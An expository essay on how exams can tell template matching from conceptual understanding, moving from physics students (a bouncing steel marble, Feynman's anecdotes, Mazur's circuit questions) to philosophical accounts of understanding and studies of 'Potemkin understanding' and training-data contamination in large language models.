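# Pattern-Matching and Conceptual Understanding in Students and Machines

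## Two ways to solve a physics problem

A student can get a physics problem right in two ways. One is to work out what is happening in the situation and apply a physical principle to it. The other is to recognise the type of problem and carry out the procedure that usually goes with it. Both may lead to the same answer and the same mark. Physics education researchers have studied the difference since the 1970s. It now also matters to people who build and test artificial intelligence (AI), because a program that answers exam questions correctly may have used either method.

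A *template* is a stored problem type and the procedure for solving it. *Template matching* means solving a problem by recognising its type and running the stored procedure, without checking that the procedure fits the situation. *Conceptual understanding* means grasping a domain's principles well enough to model a new situation, explain the answer and tell when a method does not apply. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding takes more than this.

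### The steel marble

Someone drops a steel marble from a height of one metre onto a steel table. The marble stops for an instant and bounces back up. What force does the table exert on the marble at the instant it is stationary?

Anyone who has taken introductory mechanics knows a template that seems to fit the marble problem. When a book lies on a desk or a crate stands on a floor, the object is at rest, so the forces on it balance and the upward force from the surface equals its weight, mg (the mass m times g, the acceleration of free fall, 9.8 metres per second squared). The marble is also at rest on a table, so the template gives mg.

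That answer is too small by a factor of tens of thousands. The forces on an object balance only when its acceleration is zero. At that instant the marble's velocity is zero, but its acceleration is not, because the marble is changing from moving down to moving up. Newton's second law gives N − mg = ma, where N is the force from the table and a is the upward acceleration. N equals mg for the book on the desk only because a is zero. The bounce also shows that N must exceed mg for the marble. If the table pushed up with exactly mg while the marble was at rest, the net force on the marble would be zero and it would stay at rest instead of bouncing.

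The real force depends partly on how fast the marble is moving when it hits the table. A marble that falls from height h arrives with speed √(2gh), which for one metre is √(2 × 9.81 × 1), or about 4.4 metres per second. The table has to remove all of that speed while the two are in contact, so the force also depends on how long contact lasts.

Caliano, Lo Giudice and colleagues (2025), in *The Measurement of the Impact Time to Evaluate the Plate-Thickness*, dropped a steel ball one centimetre across onto a steel plate 2.56 millimetres thick. The ball and plate completed an electric circuit while they touched, which lasted 35 microseconds (millionths of a second), apparently after a fall of 15 centimetres. Falcon, Laroche and colleagues (1998), in *Behavior of one inelastic ball bouncing repeatedly off the ground*, measured a contact time of 52 microseconds for a slightly smaller tungsten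 carbide bead that fell only 2 millimetres. In Heinrich Hertz's nineteenth-century theory of elastic contact, which is still the standard one, contact time is proportional to impact speed to the power −1/5, so faster impacts are shorter. The bead followed this law except at very low speeds. Scaled to an impact speed of 4.4 metres per second, the two measurements come to 29 and 28 microseconds.

If a marble one centimetre across touches the table for 30 microseconds, it spends about half of that time, 15 microseconds, coming to a stop. Its average acceleration while stopping is 4.43 m/s ÷ 0.000015 s, or about 295,000 metres per second squared, which is about 30,000 times g. The average force from the table is therefore about 30,000 times the marble's weight. For a four-gram marble, that is about 1,200 newtons, the weight of a 120-kilogram load.

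The force at the stationary instant is larger still, because the steel is most compressed then. Eduardo Kausel, an emeritus professor of civil engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave a short derivation in the MIT Faculty Newsletter (2018). The marble arrives with energy mgh. If the contact behaves like a spring that compresses by a distance u, it stores energy ½Fu at full compression. Setting the two equal gives F = mg(2h/u). Hertz's theory puts u at about 45 millionths of a metre for the marble above, so F is roughly 44,000 mg. Real steel would also dent a little, which would change the figure somewhat but not its order of magnitude. Even if the contact lasted ten times as long as assumed, the average force would be 3,000 mg.

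Students can answer the question without any of these figures. They only need to see that a marble moving at 4.4 metres per second has to stop almost at once, and that this takes a force far greater than its weight. Yet only about 20% of the students who were asked at MIT and Olin College of Engineering chose the right option, according to *How Deeply Are Our Students Learning?*, a 2017 article in MIT's faculty newsletter.

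The low score has more than one possible explanation. Kausel generally agreed with the article, but he asked whether the answer is obvious to someone who has never solved a problem of this kind, and he thought instructors overestimate how obvious most of their questions are. He also blamed loose wording for wrong answers to another of the article's questions. Wording seems a weaker explanation here, since mg is right only for a marble that has finished bouncing. Still, the template comes close to fitting. In the experiment by Falcon and colleagues, the bead bounced for a little over a second, then stopped leaving the surface, and the force on the sensor settled around the bead's weight. From then on, mg is correct for the same kind of object on the same kind of surface. The score alone doesn't show whether a student who answered mg applied the template without checking it, guessed, or had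 never met an impact problem.

### What the argument claims

The marble problem has the *surface features* (the objects and words in a problem) of a familiar type: an object, a table, the word "stationary". Its *deep structure*, the principle that solves it, is that force equals rate of change of momentum. Template matching goes wrong when a solver relies on surface features to identify the deep structure. Sometimes teaching causes this mistake. Leonard, Gerace and Dufresne (1999), in *Concept-Based Problem Solving*, report that many students believe the force from a surface always points vertically upward, because it did in every example they have seen. On a ramp, it points at right angles to the slope.

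Courses mostly test students with *conventional problems*, the standard end-of-chapter kind that requires a calculated answer. A *conceptual question*, such as the marble question, asks what happens and why, and takes little or no calculation to answer.

Template matching can produce correct answers to conventional problems, so those answers are weak evidence of understanding. Suppose, for example, that 95% of the students who understand mechanics pass a conventional exam, and that 80% of those who only match templates also pass. A teacher who initially thought half the class understood should raise the estimate for a student who passed from 50% to 54%. If 80% of the first group but only 10% of the second can answer a particular question, a correct answer to it should raise the estimate from 50% to 89%. The strength of the evidence depends on how differently the two groups perform, and a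 hard exam can separate them as poorly as an easy one.

Students who pass may still understand the physics, and templates can be useful. An engineer who worked out every routine calculation from first principles would get little done. In *Problem Solving and Learning Physics*, Maloney (1997) explains that the goal of a textbook problem is to find a number, and the most efficient way to do that appears to be to use an equation that contains it. He finds it understandable that students then "plug and chug", but objects to what this teaches them. Drawing on earlier research, he reports that students can succeed in general physics courses, even ones with a great deal of problem solving, without any improvement in their reasoning skills.

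### Earlier statements of the argument

The best-known version comes from the physicist Richard Feynman, who taught future teachers in Brazil. In *The Problem of Teaching Physics in Latin America*, a speech in Rio de Janeiro, Feynman (1963) recalled asking advanced students for Brewster's law. They immediately recited that when light strikes a material at an angle whose tangent equals the material's refractive index, the reflected light is completely polarised (its electric field oscillates in a single direction). He then asked what they would see if they turned a polarising filter while looking through it at sunlight reflected from the bay outside. Nobody knew until they tried it and saw the reflections brighten and dim. "With the wrong entrance clue the memorization is useless," he told the conference.

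Feynman's memoir, *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman* (1997), describes a case closer to the marble. At an oral entrance exam for an engineering school, the examiners asked a candidate what happens to light that passes at an angle through a sheet of material with a given thickness and refractive index. The candidate said that it comes out parallel to its original path but displaced, and calculated by how much. Afterwards Feynman asked him to imagine that a book on the table was made of glass, and asked what would happen to the image of something seen through it if he tilted the book. The candidate replied that the image would turn through twice the angle of the tilt, which is the rule for a mirror. He had just done the correct calculation for a sheet, but he used a different template when the sheet was described as a glass book on a table.

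Feynman found the same fault in the textbook. It printed measurements of a ball rolling down a slope, but nobody had rolled the ball. The numbers included small errors to make them look real, and they implied the acceleration of an object that slides without friction. A solid ball that rolls reaches only five-sevenths of that acceleration, because some of its energy goes into making it spin.

These are one visitor's stories, with no counts and no comparison group, and Feynman had come to expect failure by the time he questioned the candidate. Some of what he saw also differs from the marble student's problem. His class knew a definition but did not know that "a medium with an index" could mean water, whereas a student who answers mg knows what a table is. Both kinds of student can pass an exam that asks for the definition or the standard calculation.

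Mathematics teachers have their own terms for the distinction, which Skemp (1976), in *Relational and Instrumental Understanding*, credited to Stieg Mellin-Olsen. *Relational understanding* is knowing both what to do and why. *Instrumental understanding* is what Skemp had previously called "rules without reasons", and until Mellin-Olsen's remark he would not have counted it as understanding at all. He compared it to following directions through a town. A student collects like terms once the brackets are gone, just as a walker turns left at the post office. Each step depends only on what is in front of the learner, who needs new directions from someone else for every new destination. A learner with relational understanding has something like a map, and can in principle plan a route between any two points on it. To answer the marble question, a learner has to find a route without being given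 directions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and AI, extended the argument from procedures to explanations in *Guessing the Teacher's Password* (2007). A teacher asks why the side of a metal plate facing away from a radiator is warmer than the side facing it. A student who has heard several phrases about heat that term offers one of them: "because of heat conduction?" Yudkowsky calls this guessing a password. His test for an explanation is whether it tells the person giving it what to expect. Heat conduction should make the near side warmer, so a student who had thought about the phrase would notice that it makes the observation more puzzling. The only data he offers is his memory of believing, at nine, that he knew what physicists meant when they said light was made of waves. The test is still useful because it also applies to the marble. Anyone who expects the table to push with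 mg should expect the marble not to bounce.

### Why teachers do not see it

Teachers do not notice how many students learn this way, partly because the usual evidence of understanding is circular. Leonard and colleagues observe that most teachers take the ability to solve problems as proof of understanding, and that conventional assessment does not measure conceptual understanding separately. A teacher who sets conventional problems and gets correct solutions therefore has no reason to look further. Lectures do not help, because communication runs one way and the teacher may not learn that anyone is confused.

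Physics teachers' own experience as students is also a poor guide to how most students learn. Maloney points out that most physics instructors did learn physics by solving textbook problems, and so trust the method. He argues that they were motivated enough to learn from the problems, while most people in a general physics course are not physics majors and are far less motivated.

Students can also hide gaps in their understanding. In Feynman's account of Latin American classrooms, students did not ask questions because their classmates would accuse them of wasting everyone's time, so they all pretended to understand. He thought this was specific to the system he was describing, but any student who fears looking slow has a reason to keep quiet.

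Kausel adds that after teaching a subject for a while, professors assume that what is clear to them is clear to the class. He used to test his exam questions on a teaching assistant first. That may catch an ambiguous question, but it will not show when a clear one can be answered from memory. In the same issue, Alex Slocum, a professor of mechanical engineering at MIT, asked how many of the faculty could answer the 2017 article's questions themselves.

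### From students to machines

Feynman had compared asking his students for Brewster's angle to going into a computer with the right keywords. The economist Robin Hanson made the comparison literal in *Better Babblers* (2017). He describes knowledge of writing as knowledge of correlations between words. Low-order correlations concern which word tends to follow one or two others, while high-order ones depend on many elements at once. Simple counts over a large collection of text are enough to find the low-order correlations, and machine learning extends this to somewhat higher orders. After eighteen years as a professor, Hanson judged that the median student also learns mostly low-order correlations, that is, which words to use and which go together. When those correlations suggest the wrong answer to an exam question, most students usually get it wrong. He called talk based on low-order correlations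 "babbling", and predicted that machines would get steadily better at it and would first match low-quality student essays.

Hanson gives no figures for his students, and he was writing about the machines of 2017. He describes deep knowledge as very high-order correlation, produced by structures that do not reduce to low-order correlations. On that view, whether a machine understands anything depends on which correlations it has learned, so the objection that it only learns correlations does not settle the question.

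The machines now at issue are *large language models*, AI systems that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to answer questions and solve problems. In the first stage, software splits an enormous collection of text into words and pieces of words. Given a stretch of this text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the piece that actually came next more probable, and it repeats this across the whole collection. To produce text, the model picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text so far and repeats.

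In the later stages, developers train the model on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. For mathematics and programming, they often let the model attempt a problem many times, check the results automatically and strengthen whatever led to the correct ones. This has the same weakness as a conventional exam, because a check on the final answer rewards a correct result equally whether it came from a template or a principle.

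Many current models produce *written reasoning*, intermediate steps that come before the answer, like the working a student shows. These steps affect the answer because the model predicts each new piece of text from the text before it. But the steps need not match the computation that produced the answer. A model may write a tidy derivation but reach its answer another way, much as a student may write out a derivation from memory.

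*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. It is like a student seeing the exam in advance, but on a larger scale. No student has read more than a tiny part of the physics problems in print, while a model's training data may include a large share of them, often with worked solutions and sometimes reworded. A problem that is new to every student in a class may therefore be a familiar type to the model. For example, Kausel's derivation for the marble question is in MIT's faculty newsletter, which is on the public web, so a model that answers the question correctly today may have a template for exactly that question.

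## What counts as understanding, and when a test can show it

Answering the marble question correctly doesn't show that a model understands collisions if the model may have memorized the answer. To decide what would show that it does, we need an account of understanding that is specific enough to test.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

Someone can come to know from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides. But the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, whose argument appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), expects that person to keep asking questions until it is clear how the moon's pull moves the sea. On this view, knowing what causes something falls short of understanding why it happens.

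People can feel they understand something when they don't. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they know how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedaling drives a bicycle, but are often badly wrong. Asking students whether they understand is therefore a poor test.

Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford, gave a more testable account in *Understanding Why* (2016). Suppose q is the reason for some fact p. Someone who understands why p can follow someone else's explanation of p and explain p in their own words. They can infer p from q and supply q when given p. They can also make both inferences in a similar case, where the fact and reason differ slightly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as "cognitive control", meaning that the person can work with the relationship between the fact and the reason as well as assent to it.

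For the marble, p is that the table pushes with a force far greater than the marble's weight, and q is that the table must reverse the marble's motion within a few tens of microseconds. A student who had memorised a model answer could probably follow the explanation, reword it a little and get from q to p and back. The similar case is harder to answer from memory. If the marble lands on a thick cushion and the contact lasts a thousand times longer, the average force is about 30 times the marble's weight instead of 30,000 times. A student who had memorised only "30,000 times" could only repeat that number.

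### Understanding as a grasp of what depends on what

Other philosophers think these abilities come from something more basic. In their view, a person who understands grasps how things in the world depend on one another. One of them, Stephen Grimm, describes this using a map in which each point is a quantity that can vary, and an arrow from one point to another means that changing the first changes the second.

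A map for the marble would have arrows from the drop height to the impact speed, from the impact speed and the stiffness of the materials to the contact time, and from the impact speed and the contact time to the force. Someone who has this map can work out the effects of changing any quantity. A greater height gives a faster impact, a slightly shorter contact and a larger force, while a rubber table gives a longer contact and a smaller force. The map also shows what makes no difference, such as the colour of the marble. Grimm calls such maps "mobile" and argues that someone who properly grasps one must be able to work out how a change in one part affects the others. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an engine he has never seen.

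On this account, understanding takes more than correct performance. Two students could give the same answers to every question on a test, one by following the map and the other from memory, and only the first would understand. A person could also understand something without being able to put it into words. Grimm accepts that possibility, while the philosopher Linda Zagzebski ties understanding to the ability to give reasons. Anyone who marks written explanations as evidence of understanding is in effect siding with Zagzebski.

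Some philosophers doubt that understanding needs any special mental ability. Emily Sullivan points out that even knowing that a traffic light is red requires an ability, because the belief has to change when the light does. Kareem Khalifa thinks that ordinary testing of explanations against evidence is enough for understanding. This dispute over whether understanding differs in kind from knowledge matters little to an examiner, because all sides can agree that someone who understands the marble should be able to tell what would happen if the table were softer.

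### A machine that only looks things up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that no set of correct answers, however large, guarantees intelligence. He imagined a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. English has a finite number of words, and a person can type only so many in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. Block supposed that a large and clever team wrote down every conversation in which the machine's side makes sense, perhaps giving the replies his Aunt Bertha would give.

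The machine then only needs to search the list of conversations. When the questioner types a sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the questioner replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. Block concluded that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it can respond sensibly to anything for an hour, because the programmers thought of its replies, including any clever puns.

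Block compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Both games may be brilliant, but they are no evidence that the man is. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He ruled out only certain processes, such as searching a list, and allowed that Martians who think very differently from humans could still be intelligent.

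Block argued that his machine refutes a definition of intelligence even if nobody could build it, because one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. The obstacle to building it is the number of possible conversations. Block took an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, assumed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allowed about 100 sentences to the hour. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, hour-long conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

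But it matters a great deal to anyone who tests real students and machines. No physical system has room for that list, so a system that copes with an hour of unrestricted questions must be doing something else. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon went further and said that the task of intelligence is to avoid this kind of combinatorial explosion. Block answered that adding such a condition to the definition concedes his point, because the condition concerns what happens inside the system.

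Templates get around the problem of size. A template is like an entry in Block's list with blanks in it. The rule "object at rest on a level surface, force equals mg" covers a book, a crate or a piano of any mass. A few hundred such rules might cover most of the conventional problems in a mechanics course, and a student can remember that many, so the impossibility of a complete list does not rule out template matching. A language model doesn't have to store whole conversations to answer from templates either. Block himself thought that a fairly small store of conversations, combined with a few tricks, might do as well in an hour's chat as most people, because most people lose concentration and ramble.

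Block also considered a question about the day's news, which a machine whose list was finished a year earlier would fail. He replied that a castaway who has heard no news for twenty-five years can still be intelligent. This is a fair defence of a machine that lacks recent facts, but it would not excuse failing a new problem that needs only old principles, because the castaway could solve that.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's conclusion and argues that what matters is the nature of the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its processes. If so, a thorough enough test of behaviour could settle the matter, but if Block is right, a tester would also want to examine the machine's internal processes, which researchers can now partly do with language models.

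### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), the American philosopher John Searle reached a more sweeping conclusion. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the rules to pass back correct answers. They believe that someone in the room understands Chinese, but he doesn't understand any of it.

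The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out Searle's argument in two premises. If running the right program were enough to understand Chinese, anything that ran it would understand Chinese. Searle could run it and still not understand Chinese. So running a program is not enough for understanding. He argued that a program only manipulates symbols according to their shapes, while a mind attaches meanings to them.

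Searle was responding to claims about a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories using "scripts", stored outlines of familiar events such as a visit to a restaurant. This method is quite close to template matching, but Searle meant his argument to cover every possible program, including one that could answer any question.

The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of a larger system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and his notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise everything, do the work in his head and leave the room, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. Block and David Cole replied that this would put two minds in one head, and that the English speaker's ignorance doesn't show whether the other mind understands Chinese. A related reply is that a running program may create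 a new mind that is neither Searle nor the system. Others accept that the room understands nothing but say that a computer in a robot body, which could see and handle hamburgers, might learn what the word means. Still others note that we judge whether other people understand from what they say and do, and ask why we should hold the room to a stricter standard.

The dispute is hard to resolve by testing, because Searle stipulated that the room's answers are correct, so no exam could distinguish it from a Chinese speaker. If he is right, a machine could pass every physics test and still lack understanding in his sense. Tests can still show whether the machine can explain, predict and adapt in the ways that Hills and Grimm describe. Conceptual understanding, as defined at the start, consists of those abilities and the grasp of principles behind them, so tests can provide evidence about it even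 while Searle's question remains open.

Researchers also disagree about whether language models can understand. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2023), by Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer, cites a 2022 survey in which 480 researchers split 51% to 49% over whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. Mitchell and Krakauer contrast human understanding, which rests on concepts and mental models of how things work, with competence based on statistical patterns at a huge scale. They allow that this competence could turn out to be a different kind of understanding, useful for different problems.

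### Why a short exam works on people

Teachers can't ask every possible question, but a few good ones seem to tell them a lot about a student. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, and argue that the explanation may not apply to machines.

One explanation for why short tests can work for people is that they misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will reveal the mistake. Concept inventories, which are multiple-choice tests whose wrong options are common misconceptions, depend on the same regularity.

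The formal version starts with the set X of all text relevant to a concept, such as definitions and examples. An *interpretation* is a function f that assigns each item in X a 1 if it is a valid use of the concept and a 0 if it is not. There is one correct interpretation, f\*. The set F_h contains the interpretations that a human might hold, including f\*. A *keystone* is a smallest possible set of questions, S, that rules out every human misunderstanding. In symbols, if f belongs to F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

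A language model may have interpretations that no person would have. F_l is the set of interpretations open to models. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it answers every question in a keystone correctly but its interpretation is not f\*. The name comes from Potemkin villages, the sham façades supposedly put up to impress a visitor. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that a keystone is a valid test for models if F_l and F_h are the same. A weaker condition would be enough, namely that no model has a wrong interpretation that agrees with f\* on the keystone.

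As an example with invented numbers, suppose the concept is "cases in which a level surface pushes up on an object with a force exactly equal to the object's weight", and there are only five cases to judge. The table shows the correct answers and the answers that follow from three mistaken rules.

| Case | Correct answer | "If it is at rest, yes" | "Always yes" | "Rising takes extra force" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
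| Book at rest on a desk | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Book on a desk with a hand pressing down on it | no | yes | yes | no |
| Crate in a lift that is speeding up as it rises | no | no | yes | no |
| Crate in a lift rising at constant speed | yes | no | yes | no |
| Marble at the stationary instant of its bounce | no | yes | yes | no |

Suppose people hold only the four interpretations in these columns. The last two cases then form a keystone, because the correct answers are yes for the lift and no for the marble, and no mistaken rule gives both. Neither case is enough alone, since "always yes" gets the lift right and "rising takes extra force" gets the marble right. If the four interpretations are equally common, answering both cases correctly raises the probability that a person has the concept from 25% to 100%.

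Now suppose a machine could hold any interpretation at all. Five yes-or-no cases allow 2⁵, or 32, interpretations. The two keystone answers leave the other three cases open, so eight interpretations still fit, and only one is correct. If all 32 were equally likely at first, passing the keystone raises the probability that the machine has the concept from about 3% to 12.5%. With twenty cases, more than 260,000 interpretations would still fit.

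Real models lie somewhere between these extremes. They learn from human writing, which makes human interpretations more likely than arbitrary ones, but nobody knows how much more likely. The argument shows that inferring understanding from a good exam result depends on an assumption about how the test-taker can go wrong. Someone has to check that assumption for machines, though the argument doesn't prove that models misunderstand.

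### What happened when models had to use their definitions

Mancoridis and colleagues tried to test for understanding with 32 concepts: twelve literary techniques (such as the haiku and the slant rhyme), nine ideas from game theory and eleven psychological biases. They treated a correct definition as the key sign of understanding. Seven models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. Whenever a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers gave it three kinds of task that used the concept.

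In the classification task, the model had to decide whether an example fitted the concept. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples. The bias examples were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists voted on whether each post showed a given bias. In the generation task, the model had to write its own example that met extra conditions. In the editing task, it had to change an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

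The published "potemkin rates" are 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks. The 0.40 figures are plain error rates, but the researchers doubled the classification error rate so that 1 would correspond to guessing. The models actually got about 27.5% of the classifications wrong, where guessing would give 50%. Models varied a good deal, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet failing 23% of the time on generation and Qwen2-VL failing 62%.

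In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, then filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

The researchers also tested whether models contradicted themselves. They asked nine models to write examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked each model in a separate query whether its own work fitted the concept. The models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases on average, with rates from 1.5% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. This test needs no assumption about how people answer, since a solver that rejects its own example has made a mistake somewhere.

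Another procedure used questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models. When a model answered a question correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them, and grade both its answers and deliberately flawed versions of them. The grades were wrong about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding because the procedure can miss wrong answers that the model approves.

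### How far the experiment supports the argument

The argument is weakest where it uses a definition as the keystone. The blog post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students also memorise definitions and types of problem, and pass exams without deep understanding. Feynman's students in Brazil, for example, could recite Brewster's law but not apply it. So people, like machines, can give a correct definition and then fail to use it. This doesn't refute the formal argument, because a definition that people can recite without understanding isn't a keystone.

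Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. In a further analysis, they counted a model as having passed the keystone only if it also classified several examples correctly, and then checked whether it got ten more right. Requiring more correct examples improved the results only modestly. This analysis is better evidence than the main rates because it shows that success on a few uses of a concept did not guarantee success on the next ten.

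The experiment had no human comparison group. The researchers instead judged from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make the same mistakes. Some of the tasks look hard for anyone. One asked for a three-by-three payoff table in which every number is different and exactly a given number of outcomes are Pareto optimal, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. Someone who understands Pareto optimality could still make a mistake building that table. The type of task clearly matters, since Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory, while Claude 3.5 failed none of those on psychological biases.

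Some of the errors may also come from disputable labels. Whether a Reddit post shows "naive cynicism" is partly a matter of opinion, unlike whether a strategy is dominant. Every model except Llama-3.3 did worst, or tied for worst, at classifying the biases, and Llama-3.3 did only slightly worse on literary techniques than on the biases. DeepSeek-R1 got 41% of the biases wrong but only 9% of the game theory examples.

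The grading procedure has a similar problem. In the published example, Claude 3.5 correctly worked out that two people whose grandparents' fathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked its own answer wrong. Many people who understand family trees would hesitate over that question. The formal definition can't distinguish a single lapse in a long calculation from a settled misunderstanding, because it assumes that a solver always gives the same answer to the same question.

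The seven models in the main experiment came out between May 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the error rates describe an older generation. The logical point doesn't depend on those rates and would apply even to a model that scored 100% on an exam designed for people.

The test of Mancoridis and colleagues can catch a solver that is right on the exam and wrong elsewhere, but not one that is right everywhere for the wrong reasons. Block's machine, with a complete list, would classify every example correctly and so have no potemkins, yet Block would deny that it understood anything.

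### Choosing questions that separate the two methods

A test can distinguish template matching from conceptual understanding only where the two give different answers. In the table of five cases, a student who follows the rule "if it is at rest, yes" is right about the book on the desk and the lift that is speeding up, and so would get full marks on an exam with only those two cases. Adding fifty more books on desks would not expose the mistake, but adding the marble would.

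To write such a question, the examiner has to know which template the solver is likely to use. Teachers can draw on long experience of the mistakes students commonly make. Testers are much less sure which mistakes a machine might make, so they have to vary the questions widely and look for contradictions between answers. They also have to keep the deciding question out of the training data.

A student can also get a deciding question wrong because of careless reading, unclear wording or an arithmetic slip. Examiners can reduce the chance of mistaking these for a lack of understanding by pairing the question with an equally difficult one on which the template works. If a student gets the book question right and the marble question wrong, an arithmetic slip is an unlikely explanation.

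A correct answer rules out only the templates that would have produced a wrong one. A student who says that the table pushes the marble with more than its weight may understand momentum, or may believe that anything about to rise needs an extra push. The examiner could find out which by asking about the crate in the lift rising at constant speed.

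## Exam questions that ask about one concept in two forms

In 1991 the Harvard physicist Eric Mazur put two questions about electric circuits on one exam. One asked for a calculation, and the other asked only what would happen. He had taught introductory physics to science and engineering students since 1984 and had seen little wrong with the results. His students did well on problems he considered difficult and gave him very good evaluations.

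Mazur (2007), in *Confessions of a converted lecturer*, recalls that he began to doubt his students' understanding of physics in 1990, when he read articles by Ibrahim Halloun and David Hestenes on what students believe about motion. According to the articles, all students could recite Newton's third law after a couple of months of physics, that is, that two objects always push on each other with equal force, and most could use it in numerical problems. Yet many still believed that a heavy truck pushes harder on a light car than the car pushes on the truck. Mazur's first reaction was "Not my students". When he gave his class the researchers' simple test, one student asked whether to answer according to what Mazur had taught them or "by the way I think about these things". The class did hardly better on it than on a midterm about rotation, which he had thought was far harder.

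### The Harvard circuit questions

Mazur then began pairing simple qualitative questions with harder calculations on the same concept. The two circuit questions were the first and last of five problems on a midterm in the spring of 1991, when he still taught the class through conventional lectures.

The last problem showed a circuit with two batteries, of 12 and 8 volts, and resistors of 2, 4 and 6 ohms. Students had to calculate the current in the 2-ohm resistor and the voltage between two marked points. The standard method uses Kirchhoff's laws, by which the total current into a junction equals the total current out, and the voltage gains and drops around any closed loop cancel. For this circuit, the laws give two equations to solve together.

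The first problem had no numbers. Three identical light bulbs, A, B and C, are in series with a battery, and a switch can connect a plain wire across C. Students had to say whether closing the switch would increase, decrease or leave unchanged the brightness of A and B, the brightness of C, the current from the battery, the voltage across each bulb and the total power.

With the switch closed, the current bypasses C through the wire, which has almost no resistance, so C goes out. The battery now drives current through two bulbs instead of three. If the battery's voltage is V and each bulb's resistance is R, the quantities change as follows.

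| Quantity | Switch open | Switch closed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current from the battery | V/3R | V/2R | 1.5 times as large |
| Voltage across A, and across B | V/3 | V/2 | 1.5 times as large |
| Voltage across C | V/3 | 0 | falls to zero |
| Power of A, and of B | V²/9R | V²/4R | 2.25 times as large |
| Power of C | V²/9R | 0 | falls to zero |
| Total power | V²/3R | V²/2R | 1.5 times as large |

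A real filament's resistance rises as it gets hotter, so real bulbs would change by smaller factors. The answer requires only the directions of the changes, which stay the same.

Students averaged 6.9 out of 10 on the resistor problem and 4.9 on the bulb question. Over 40% believed that closing the switch would not change the battery's current, and that this current would split at the junction above C and rejoin below it. A student who believes this will expect A and B to stay as bright as before and C to dim. Only the answer about C earns marks. Each part was worth two points, which would explain why many students scored exactly two.

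Many students with this misconception still solved the resistor problem. Nothing in that circuit changes, so they could use Kirchhoff's laws to find the currents without relying on their false belief about how a battery responds to a change.

Mazur also compared each student's two scores. They were within three points of each other for 52% of students, while 39% did substantially worse on the bulb question and 9% did substantially worse on the resistor problem. Some students scored ten on the resistor problem and zero on the bulb question. Many similar pairs of problems during the rest of the semester showed the same pattern.

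### Why the bulb question might have been harder

Mazur concluded that students can do well on conventional problems by memorising algorithms without understanding the physics. The scores are consistent with that conclusion but don't rule out others. Tiredness or lack of time is unlikely to explain the lower scores on the bulb question, because it came first and the resistor problem came last.

A difference in difficulty is harder to rule out as an explanation. Mazur expected most physicists to find the bulb question easier, but the two questions were marked differently. The bulb question had five short answers worth two points each, whereas a grader can give partial credit for a sensible start on a calculation. The two-point gap between the averages therefore means little by itself. The students who scored ten on the calculation and zero on the bulb question are better evidence, because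 a question that was only slightly harder for everyone should not have reduced a perfect score to zero. It would help to know how much students' scores differ between two conventional problems on the same topic, but Mazur doesn't report this.

Some of the gap may also come from familiarity, because the students had practised many problems like the resistor problem and probably few like the bulb question. This effect is hard to separate from Mazur's explanation, because students learn templates by practising one kind of problem. For a language model, the gap could disappear or even reverse, because Mazur's bulb question is now in print and online in several places and may be in the training data.

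A wrong answer to the bulb question also doesn't prove that a student used a template. A student who thinks a battery always supplies the same current can reason carefully from that false model of the circuit and get almost every part wrong. Another student might have no model and only remember that current splits at a junction. The two students could give identical answers, and Mazur's scores don't distinguish them.

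### What happened when the teaching changed

Later in 1991 Mazur began teaching with a method he called Peer Instruction. Students read about a topic before class. In class, he lectured on one point for seven to ten minutes and asked a short conceptual question. Students had a minute to answer alone and a minute or two to persuade their neighbours, then answered again. If too few were right, he went over the point in more detail and asked another question.

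For one question, students had to say whether a brick held deeper under water takes more force to hold in place than one just below the surface. It takes the same force, because both bricks displace the same weight of water. During the discussion, 29% of the class changed from a wrong answer to the right one, and 3% changed from right to wrong.

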